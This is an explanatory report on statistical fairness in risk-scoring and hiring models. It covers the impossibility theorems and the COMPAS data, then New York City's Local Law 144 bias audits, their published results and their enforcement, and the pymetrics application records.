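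### Why the error rates had to differ

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings were connected. Her paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives an equation that links the base rate to the PPV and error rates of any model that sorts people into two categories.

Let *p* be a group's base rate and *N* its size. The group has *pN* positives, so the number of true positives is TPR × *pN*. It has (1 − *p*)*N* other members, so the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*. The PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, which means that the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

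$$\frac{\text{FPR}\times(1-p)}{\text{TPR}\times p}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the lender also tests its model on 1,000 applicants from group B, of whom only 20% miss a payment. The TPR is again 60% and the PPV again 75%. The model flags 120 of the 200 people who miss a payment. For the PPV to be 75%, it must flag 160 people in total, so 40 of the flags are mistakes. Those 40 come from the 800 people who paid on time, which is an FPR of 5%. The equation gives the same answers:

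$$\text{Group A: }\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times0.6=0.20$$

$$\text{Group B: }\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times0.6=0.05$$

A reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be flagged for refusal as one from group B, even though flagged applicants are equally likely to be unreliable in both groups.

The same calculation helps explain the COMPAS figures. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so base rates account for much of the gap but not all of it. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS also assigned higher scores to a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, which tends to come with more false positives.

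Criminal history does not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. If a high score added a year to a sentence, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would give Black defendants with no new arrest an average of about two and a half months more than white defendants with no new arrest.

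Closing one gap between groups can open another. If COMPAS had kept the PPVs equal and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white rate, it would have missed around 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. But for a US lender, separate cut-offs by race would be disparate treatment.

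### The theorem for scores

COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and many credit models give a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models of this kind. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
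- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

Their theorem is that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs little more than averages. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

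$$px+(1-p)y=p$$

For group A, with a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to *y* = 1 − *x*. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it becomes *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The model would have to give a score of 1 to everyone who misses a payment and 0 to everyone else.

If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears. A lender could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, although that score would not help the lender choose between applicants. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a loan officer who estimates probabilities would not avoid the conflict.

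*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) relates the size of the gaps, which the theorem alone doesn't give, to the model's accuracy. It shows that if a model's scores are accurate on average across the population, the miscalibration between groups and the imbalance in scores add up, with suitable weights, to the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. If accuracy stays the same, reducing one kind of unfairness must therefore increase another. In the paper's experiments on the COMPAS data, standard fairness methods mostly traded one kind of unfairness for another, and they often made the total larger because they reduced accuracy. Better predictions shrink the total, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum, so a small total does not guarantee that every gap is small.

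Equalising even one error rate across groups can make a model less accurate. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a calibrated model can satisfy only one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates, and that the result is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

### Demographic parity conflicts with the others too

The share of a group that a model flags is

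$$p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)\times\text{FPR}$$

If the lender's model satisfied equalized odds, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, it would flag 40% of group A and 28% of group B. When base rates differ, these shares can match only if the TPR equals the FPR. The model would then flag reliable and unreliable applicants at the same rate, so its flags would not help tell them apart.

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration for a similar reason. If every score is equally common in both groups, and each score corresponds to the same probability in both, the groups must have the same base rate. When base rates differ, a calibrated model's selection rates may happen to match at one cut-off, but they can't match at every cut-off. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a general proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates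 differ.

Even a model that predicted perfectly would approve the two groups at different rates. It would satisfy equalized odds and calibration, but it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The approval rates would therefore be 50% and 80%, an impact ratio of 0.63. Under disparate impact law, the lender could still try to justify that gap.

### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility results mostly show conflicts between criteria that were already poor measures of fairness. They propose that a decision maker estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose one threshold by weighing the harms and benefits of each decision, and apply it to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court would detain anyone with at least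 a 50% risk of committing a crime.

A single threshold usually produces different error rates. Suppose a lender has accurate risk estimates that take only two values, 20% and 80%, and refuses everyone at 80%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 80% risk, all refused | 500 | 100 |
| Applicants at 20% risk, all approved | 500 | 900 |
| Applicants who would pay on time | 500 | 740 |
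| Refused applicants who would pay on time | 100 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 2.7% |

The lender treats people with the same risk identically, but the false positive rate is about seven times as high in group A. Discrimination would show up in how the lender treats similar people near the threshold, but the error rate also depends on how many people are far above or below it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

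Corbett-Davies and Goel give other cases in which the false positive rate is misleading. Suppose the police start arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and the courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the group now includes more low-risk people, but Black people are worse off. A developer can also lower a group's false positive rate by making worse predictions about it. In the Broward County data, equalising the rates this way meant blurring the differences between Black defendants until the scores ranked them barely better than chance.

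Using separate thresholds also has drawbacks. In an example based on the same data, the best threshold for detention is assumed to be a 25% risk of violent crime. Equalising the false positive rates then requires thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often be Black.

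Their argument depends on accurate risk estimates, and calibration is weak evidence of accuracy. They describe a bank that scores applicants only by ZIP code. If Black and white residents of each ZIP code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. But the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones who live in areas with high default rates. A reviewer who sees good calibration should also check whether the model ignores information, such as income or credit history, that would separate good applicants from bad ones.

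A model can also be calibrated for one protected attribute but not for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to correct for this. If a US lender used separate models for men and women, that would again be disparate treatment.

Philosophers disagree about how far the argument goes. In one thought experiment, people carry coins with known chances of landing heads, and a predictor reads those chances correctly. The predictor seems perfectly fair, yet it can violate most of the statistical criteria apart from calibration. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, those criteria are not necessary in every case, but the example doesn't carry over to most automated systems in use. That seems right for credit, since nobody knows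 an applicant's true chance of default. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* tentatively argues that it is sometimes right to equalise error rates even when doing so worsens calibration.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue persuasively that a gap in error rates doesn't prove discrimination, but the gap may still matter to the people who face the higher error rate. In the two-value example, a reliable applicant from group A has a one in five chance of refusal because the lender can't distinguish them from riskier applicants. Better information could reduce that chance without a separate threshold for each group.

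### Accepting small gaps

The theorems rule out exact equality, but reviewers rarely insist on it. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps of around five percentage points and tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute or similar characteristic. The combinations came from five datasets, which included Taiwanese loans and Ukrainian school exams. For 29 of the combinations, they could select a set of people for which the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV were all nearly equal across groups.

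The lender example shows why this can work. Suppose the base rates were 50% and 40%. With a PPV of 75% and a TPR of 60% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 20% and 13%. If the lender lets the PPVs (77.5% and 72.5%) and the TPRs (57.5% and 62.5%) each differ by five points, the false positive rates become 16.7% and 15.8%. The same adjustment is not enough for base rates of 50% and 20%, where the false positive rates still differ by about 11 points.

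This fits a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Bell and colleagues generally found more room for compromise when the base rates were closer together or the PPV was higher. They found no solution for Ukraine's German exam, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Comparing combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, usually widens the largest gap in base rates and so leaves less room for compromise.

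Their experiment shows that suitable selections exist, but not that a developer can find them. The program that made the selections used everyone's actual outcome, which a lender doesn't have when deciding on applications. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) offer a more practical method in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, which adjusts the outputs of an existing model. They report that it improved demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time, with little loss of performance.

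A small gap in percentage points can also be large in relative terms. False positive rates of 2% and 6% are within a five-point margin, but reliable applicants in the second group are three times as likely to be refused. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes more generally that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can affect the result.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

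All of these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. COMPAS is supposed to predict new crimes, but the data record new arrests. Chouldechova points out that the police solve only a minority of crimes, citing FBI figures of 46% for violent crime and 19.4% for property crime. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and every error rate may be wrong.

Suppose 40% of each group commits an offence, and the police catch three quarters of the offenders in group A but only half in group B. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, although the true rates are equal. A score that corresponds to a 30% chance of arrest in both groups looks calibrated, but it corresponds to a 40% chance of offending in group A and 60% in group B. The score therefore overstates the risk of people in group A relative to group B. A reviewer with only the arrest data could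 not detect this error.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and accept that it has no easy solution. They suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to it, such as arrests for violent offences rather than minor ones. Hiring models have a similar problem if they learn from ratings given by prejudiced supervisors, since a model could predict those ratings equally well for every group and still reproduce their prejudice. Loan default is a more objective outcome, but a lender that used to charge one group higher interest may have caused some of that group's defaults. This is a reason to be cautious when banks accept historical default rates as a justification for a disparity.

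Changing the data until the base rates match is not a reliable fix. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data in this way. The resampling appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

A base rate can also be accurate and still result from past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it misleading to call a model unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns, although they agree that policymakers may want to change those patterns. Green (2021) objects in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the impossibility arises from analysing each decision in isolation, and argues for looking at the wider inequalities around it. On that view, a reviewer should also ask what the organisation does with a prediction.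 For example, US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment mainly to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending. A false positive there may give someone support they don't need, whereas a false positive in a pretrial assessment can lead to someone being jailed unnecessarily.

### Choosing a criterion by who bears the error

A reviewer can start by asking which mistake does the most harm to the people the model assesses. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) recommends justifying a metric this way, and gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a false negative may be the costliest error because a sick patient goes without treatment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise has auditors define the benefit or harm to the people affected before they settle on a criterion. This might lead to the following choices:

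| Use of the model | Mistake that costs the person most | Figure to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing credit to people flagged as likely to default | Refusing someone who would have repaid | False positive rate |
| Recommending job applicants for interview | Passing over someone who would have done the job well | True positive rate |
| Offering tutoring to students flagged as likely to fail | Missing a student who needs help | True positive rate |
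| Selling a risk score to lenders who set their own cut-offs | Getting a score that overstates the risk | Calibration |

False positives and false negatives may harm different people. In pretrial detention, false positives harm defendants who are detained unnecessarily, while false negatives harm the victims of crimes that released defendants commit. In lending, when a bank approves someone who defaults, the bank loses money and the borrower faces fees and a damaged credit record. A reviewer who asks a bank to approve more people from one group should therefore check how often the newly approved customers default.

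The reviewer should choose the criterion before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can often find one, among so many, that the model passes. Bell and colleagues likewise advise deciding beforehand how large a gap to tolerate, and recommend consulting the people affected and experts in the field. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) also urges developers to be open about the trade-offs, which in practice means reporting the unfavorable figures along with the one for the chosen criterion.

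For the bank's credit-card model, the obvious error rate to compare is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses. But the bank can't calculate this from its own records, because it sees repayments only from customers it approved. It can check whether approved customers with the same score default equally often in each group, which tests calibration above the cut-off. To learn about the people it refused, the bank would need to see how they repaid other lenders, or approve a small random sample of them and see whether they repay. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, which is probably one reason reviewers in both fields rely heavily on selection rates.

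## What published hiring audits in New York City show

New York City also relies on selection rates. Employers must publish the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires, so outsiders can read the impact ratios of some commercial models without anyone's permission. The audits contain no error rates, because the law doesn't require auditors to check whether a tool picked the people who would have done the job well.

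### Which tools need an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to software that helps employers screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. It covers only software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

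Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the others. The second gives the score 30% and an interview 40%, so it doesn't need one. Applicants face the same model at both firms and can't see the weights. Many employers probably have no exact weights, which makes it easy to argue either way about whether they need an audit.

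### What the audit must contain

The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for 23 groups: two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. The auditor also reports how many applicants had no recorded sex or race. The auditor may not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, and may not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool.

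Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results on the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after the last use. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

In an example DCWP wrote to explain its rules, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit." Among Hispanic men, 75% score above the median, compared with 35% of white men and 25% of Asian women. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and DCWP adds no warning. An employer that posts this ratio on time complies with Local Law 144, which does not require it to repair the tool.

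Other discrimination laws still apply, though, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can read the published results, so an employer with bad results takes a risk by publishing them. An employer that doesn't publish faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### Scores and the median

For scoring tools, DCWP's first draft of the rules had auditors compare each group's average score. The final version has them compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both measures can miss a disparity at the cut-off an employer uses. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that conducts many of these audits.

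In one constructed example, two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the standard deviations are 6 and 14, an employer that interviews everyone above 60 would pick about 5% of the group with the smaller spread and 24% of the other, a ratio of 0.2. A cut-off of 40 would instead favor the group with the smaller spread, and the employer would pick 95% of that group and 76% of the other.

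Filippi and colleagues also had real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, every group had the same result under the four-fifths rule whether the cut-off was the median or the company's own. In three, a ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median. The clearest case was for candidates of two or more races, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off. In another, the difference was small, with 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the company's cut-off. In the remaining comparison, the ratio for Asian candidates was just below 0.8 at the median, at 0.799, but 0.91 at the company's cut-off.

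The median measure did reasonably well here, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, they suggest using the ratio at that cut-off. Auditors could add this figure without a change in the law, since DCWP's rules only set out the minimum.

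### One audit from start to finish

In July 2025 the auditing firm BABL AI completed an audit of a tool from the vendor Harver. Applicants play games that measure behavioural traits, and the tool compares their results with a model for the job. It then places each applicant in one of three tiers: "Do Not Recommend," "Recommend" or "Highly Recommend." The published document, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, combines BABL AI's report with a short covering summary for readers without a statistical background. These are the main results:

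| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 164,014 | 54.5% | 1.00 |
| Women | 119,242 | 54.0% | 0.99 |
| Black | 16,908 | 59.0% | 1.00 |
| White | 63,086 | 57.1% | 0.97 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15,030 | 54.2% | 0.92 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 53.9% | 0.91 |
| Two or more races | 2,440 | 52.7% | omitted |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 398 | 58.5% | omitted |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 378 | 54.2% | omitted |
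| Race unknown | 317,513 | not reported | none |

Every published ratio is above 0.9, including those for combinations of race and sex. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the larger groups, but in the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, they had a lower rate than white applicants.

Harver did the testing itself, using data from 2024 applicants. BABL AI then read the documents, interviewed employees, inspected samples of the data and watched some of the calculations. Financial audits work the same way: a company prepares its own accounts and an outsider checks them. The approach is legitimate, but readers may assume that an "independent" audit means the auditor did the testing.

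"Selected" here means scoring above the 50th percentile for the job's model, the default boundary of the "Recommend" tier. Harver's customers can change that boundary. The summary gives no ratios for the "Highly Recommend" tier, so employers that interview only those applicants learn little from it about their own process.

The rule that lets auditors leave out groups below 2% of the data also affected the results. American Indian or Alaska Native women had the highest selection rate of the 14 combined groups, at 64.5%. Measured against that rate, men of two or more races would have an impact ratio of 0.78. BABL AI left both groups out of the ratios, and the lowest published ratio for a combined group is 0.92. Leaving the women out is defensible because their rate is based on only 138 people, but the exclusions raised the lowest ratio from below 0.8 to above it.

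BABL AI gave the tool a "PASS" on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. Under its criteria, a tool with a ratio below 0.8 can also pass if the vendor supplies a justification. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. This may be because, by its own description, the firm drafts the report after the client has met the criteria.

BABL AI passed pymetrics' tool in its audit but wrote that it had not certified the model as "bias-free," and it took no position on whether the tool falls under Local Law 144. In the covering summary, pymetrics calls its tools "fair and unbiased," so an applicant who reads only those opening pages sees a stronger claim than the auditor made.

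The biggest gap is in the last row of the table. Harver didn't know the race of 67% of the applicants.

### How few audits anyone could find

The city keeps no central register of audits, so researchers have to search employers' websites one by one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students do this in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers use to tell applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had posted both.

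The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work. More importantly, 18 out of 391 can't be read as a compliance rate. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have bad results that it would rather not post. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

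One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool. Another had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. The researchers couldn't establish why, and the firm may have stopped using the tool. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so the published audits probably look better than the full set would.

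Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, with six researchers spending hundreds of hours. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. A report may cover several tools or jobs, and the 44 reports contained 116 separate audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find 2024 successors for only 13 of their 25 reports for 2023. Some employers had posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

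Even the published reports often lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the tool was first used, though the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they couldn't tell which job the tool was for, but the law doesn't require employers to disclose that. A few omitted the auditor's name.

### Why one count found few low ratios and another found many

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 distinct reports, and nine were below 0.8. They reported that 96% were above 0.8, although their counts imply nearly 98%. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they examined had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits.

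A full audit has 23 groups, and auditors leave out roughly a fifth of the ratios because the groups are too small, which leaves about 18. If each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.96^{18}\approx 0.52$$

That is almost exactly the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues report, though the match is partly luck. Ratios in the same audit are not independent, since a tool that rarely selects Asian applicants will usually have low ratios for Asian men and Asian women too. And if the true share of low ratios is nine in 386, the same calculation gives only 35%. The later and larger collection probably contained more low ratios, but most of the apparent conflict comes from the teams counting different things.

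Gerchick and colleagues also counted each audit's results by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined as separate sets, and found that 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern in which group did worse.

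Some of these low ratios are surely due to chance in small groups. Employers don't have to publish significance tests, but readers can often run their own using the applicant numbers in the summary.

Ratios above 1 appeared in 54% of the audits. Nearly all came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, in its work on tools from the vendor HireVue for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Because of the way DCI combined data, it sometimes compared groups against one that didn't have the highest selection rate. The 54% therefore mostly reflects one firm's method rather than a widespread misreading of the rules.

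In a few audits, a high selection rate was unfavorable to applicants. The vendor HackerRank has a tool that detects plagiarism in applicants' work, and the groups it "selects" more often are those it flags more often for plagiarism. Gerchick and colleagues therefore left HackerRank's tools out of their count of low ratios.

### Invented applicants and other employers' applicants

An auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, DCWP's rules allow test data, which is any other data, as long as the summary explains where it came from. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

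One audit used test scores from a random number generator. If everyone's score is drawn at random from the same range, large groups will have nearly equal selection rates however the tool treats real applicants. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither result is evidence about how the tool works in practice.

An employer may rely on historical data from other employers that use the same tool if it has never used the tool itself or if it adds its own records to the pool. The rules set no minimum share for its own records. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it, and they found identical figures in audits from different employers. An employer can therefore post a good pooled ratio even if its own applicants fare much worse, as applicants for some positions in the pymetrics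 records did.

Pooling data across employers is useful because a small employer may hire too few people for its own figures to be reliable. But an auditor could publish the employer's own figures next to the pooled ones.

### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could change the results. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *k*, and another *x* applicants didn't state their race. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one. The true rate *s* must therefore satisfy

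$$\frac{k}{n+x}\;\le\; s\;\le\;\frac{k+x}{n+x}$$

If a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of whom were selected, and another 40 applicants are unknown, the lower bound on the group's selection rate is 50/140, or 36%, and the upper bound is 90/140, or 64%. To get bounds on the impact ratio, Gerchick and colleagues divide both figures by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they assume stays the same. If that rate is 55%, the published ratio is 0.91, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.65 or as high as 1.17. A ratio above 1 would mean that this group was the most selected.

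In the audits that disclosed enough data to calculate this, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for each group separately, although the applicants whose race or sex is unknown can't all belong to every group at once. If they have the same racial and sex mix as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt this assumption too, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who give it.

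Both percentages measure how little the published figures rule out, not how many tools have low ratios. For Black applicants in the Harver audit, the selection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 98% under the extreme assumption, and from 20% to 86% under the milder one. With so many people missing, bounds of this kind are too wide to be useful.

Employers could easily narrow these ranges, because they know whether the tool selected each applicant even when they don't know the applicant's race. In the earlier example of the group of 100, if the tool selected 20 of the 40 unknown applicants, the worst case for the group is that only the 20 rejected applicants belong to it, which makes its rate 50/120, or 42%. In the best case, only the 20 selected applicants belong to it, and the rate is 70/120, or 58%. The range shrinks from 28 percentage points to about 17. Gerchick and colleagues recommend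 that auditors publish selection rates for people with missing data, which the law doesn't require. For Harver's 317,513 applicants of unknown race, that rate would be more informative than several of the ratios in the table.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP did not want to regulate AI. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a council committee that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She said it took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

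In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit casts doubt on the low number of complaints, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 information line to complain about hiring tools never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of the auditing firm DCI, that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

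DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits. According to DLA Piper, it found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, and nobody has ruled on them. The difference is too large for strictness alone to explain, and the Comptroller found that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it made these decisions.

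The sample of 32 companies was also skewed toward compliance. DCWP took them from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore couldn't catch the most basic violation, failing to publish an audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, though Timko and Schmidt note that it may look into some. A complaint-driven system suits this law badly because applicants can't see how much weight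 an employer gives to a score, so they have little basis for a complaint.

### What changed in 2026

The agency's leadership changed after Mayor Zohran Mamdani's election. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. By November, DCWP also had more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Both law firms were writing about the agency's work in general, most of which does not involve hiring tools.

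The audit requirement remained in effect, and in August the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still treated the Comptroller's findings as the main news about it. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the New York City Council ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

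## What the decision records of deployed systems show

A Local Law 144 summary reduces thousands of decisions to about two dozen ratios. The underlying records have a row for every decision, usually with the date, the job, the outcome and, for some people, their race or sex. A reviewer with these records can split them by job or year, or follow one applicant from employer to employer. Vendors and public agencies rarely give outsiders access to them. When they have, the outsiders found gaps between groups that the totals didn't show.

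### Four million applications to one vendor

In the largest of these cases, pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records of 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people had submitted them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

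Applicants play up to 16 online games that are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees play from how random people in its database play. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to read the lowest-scoring ones.

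The pooled selection rates, including the 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, pass the four-fifths rule for every group, and pymetrics's own researchers had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
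| Adverse impact before the multiple-testing correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact after the correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

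The last four rows use the corrected count. The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes them as shares of applicants.

The average shortfall at the flagged positions was 29 percentage points for Black applicants (11,513 missing recommendations out of 39,986 applications) and 25 points for Asian applicants. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so an auditor with these records would know which positions to examine first.

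### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI explains the effect with warehouse and finance jobs. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 195 of 300 (65%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.08 |
| Finance job | 35 of 100 (35%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.58 |
| Both jobs pooled | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.96 |

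The finance job has a serious gap, but in the combined figures, a small advantage for Black applicants at the larger warehouse job almost cancels it. The warehouse job itself passes because white applicants there have an impact ratio of 0.92.

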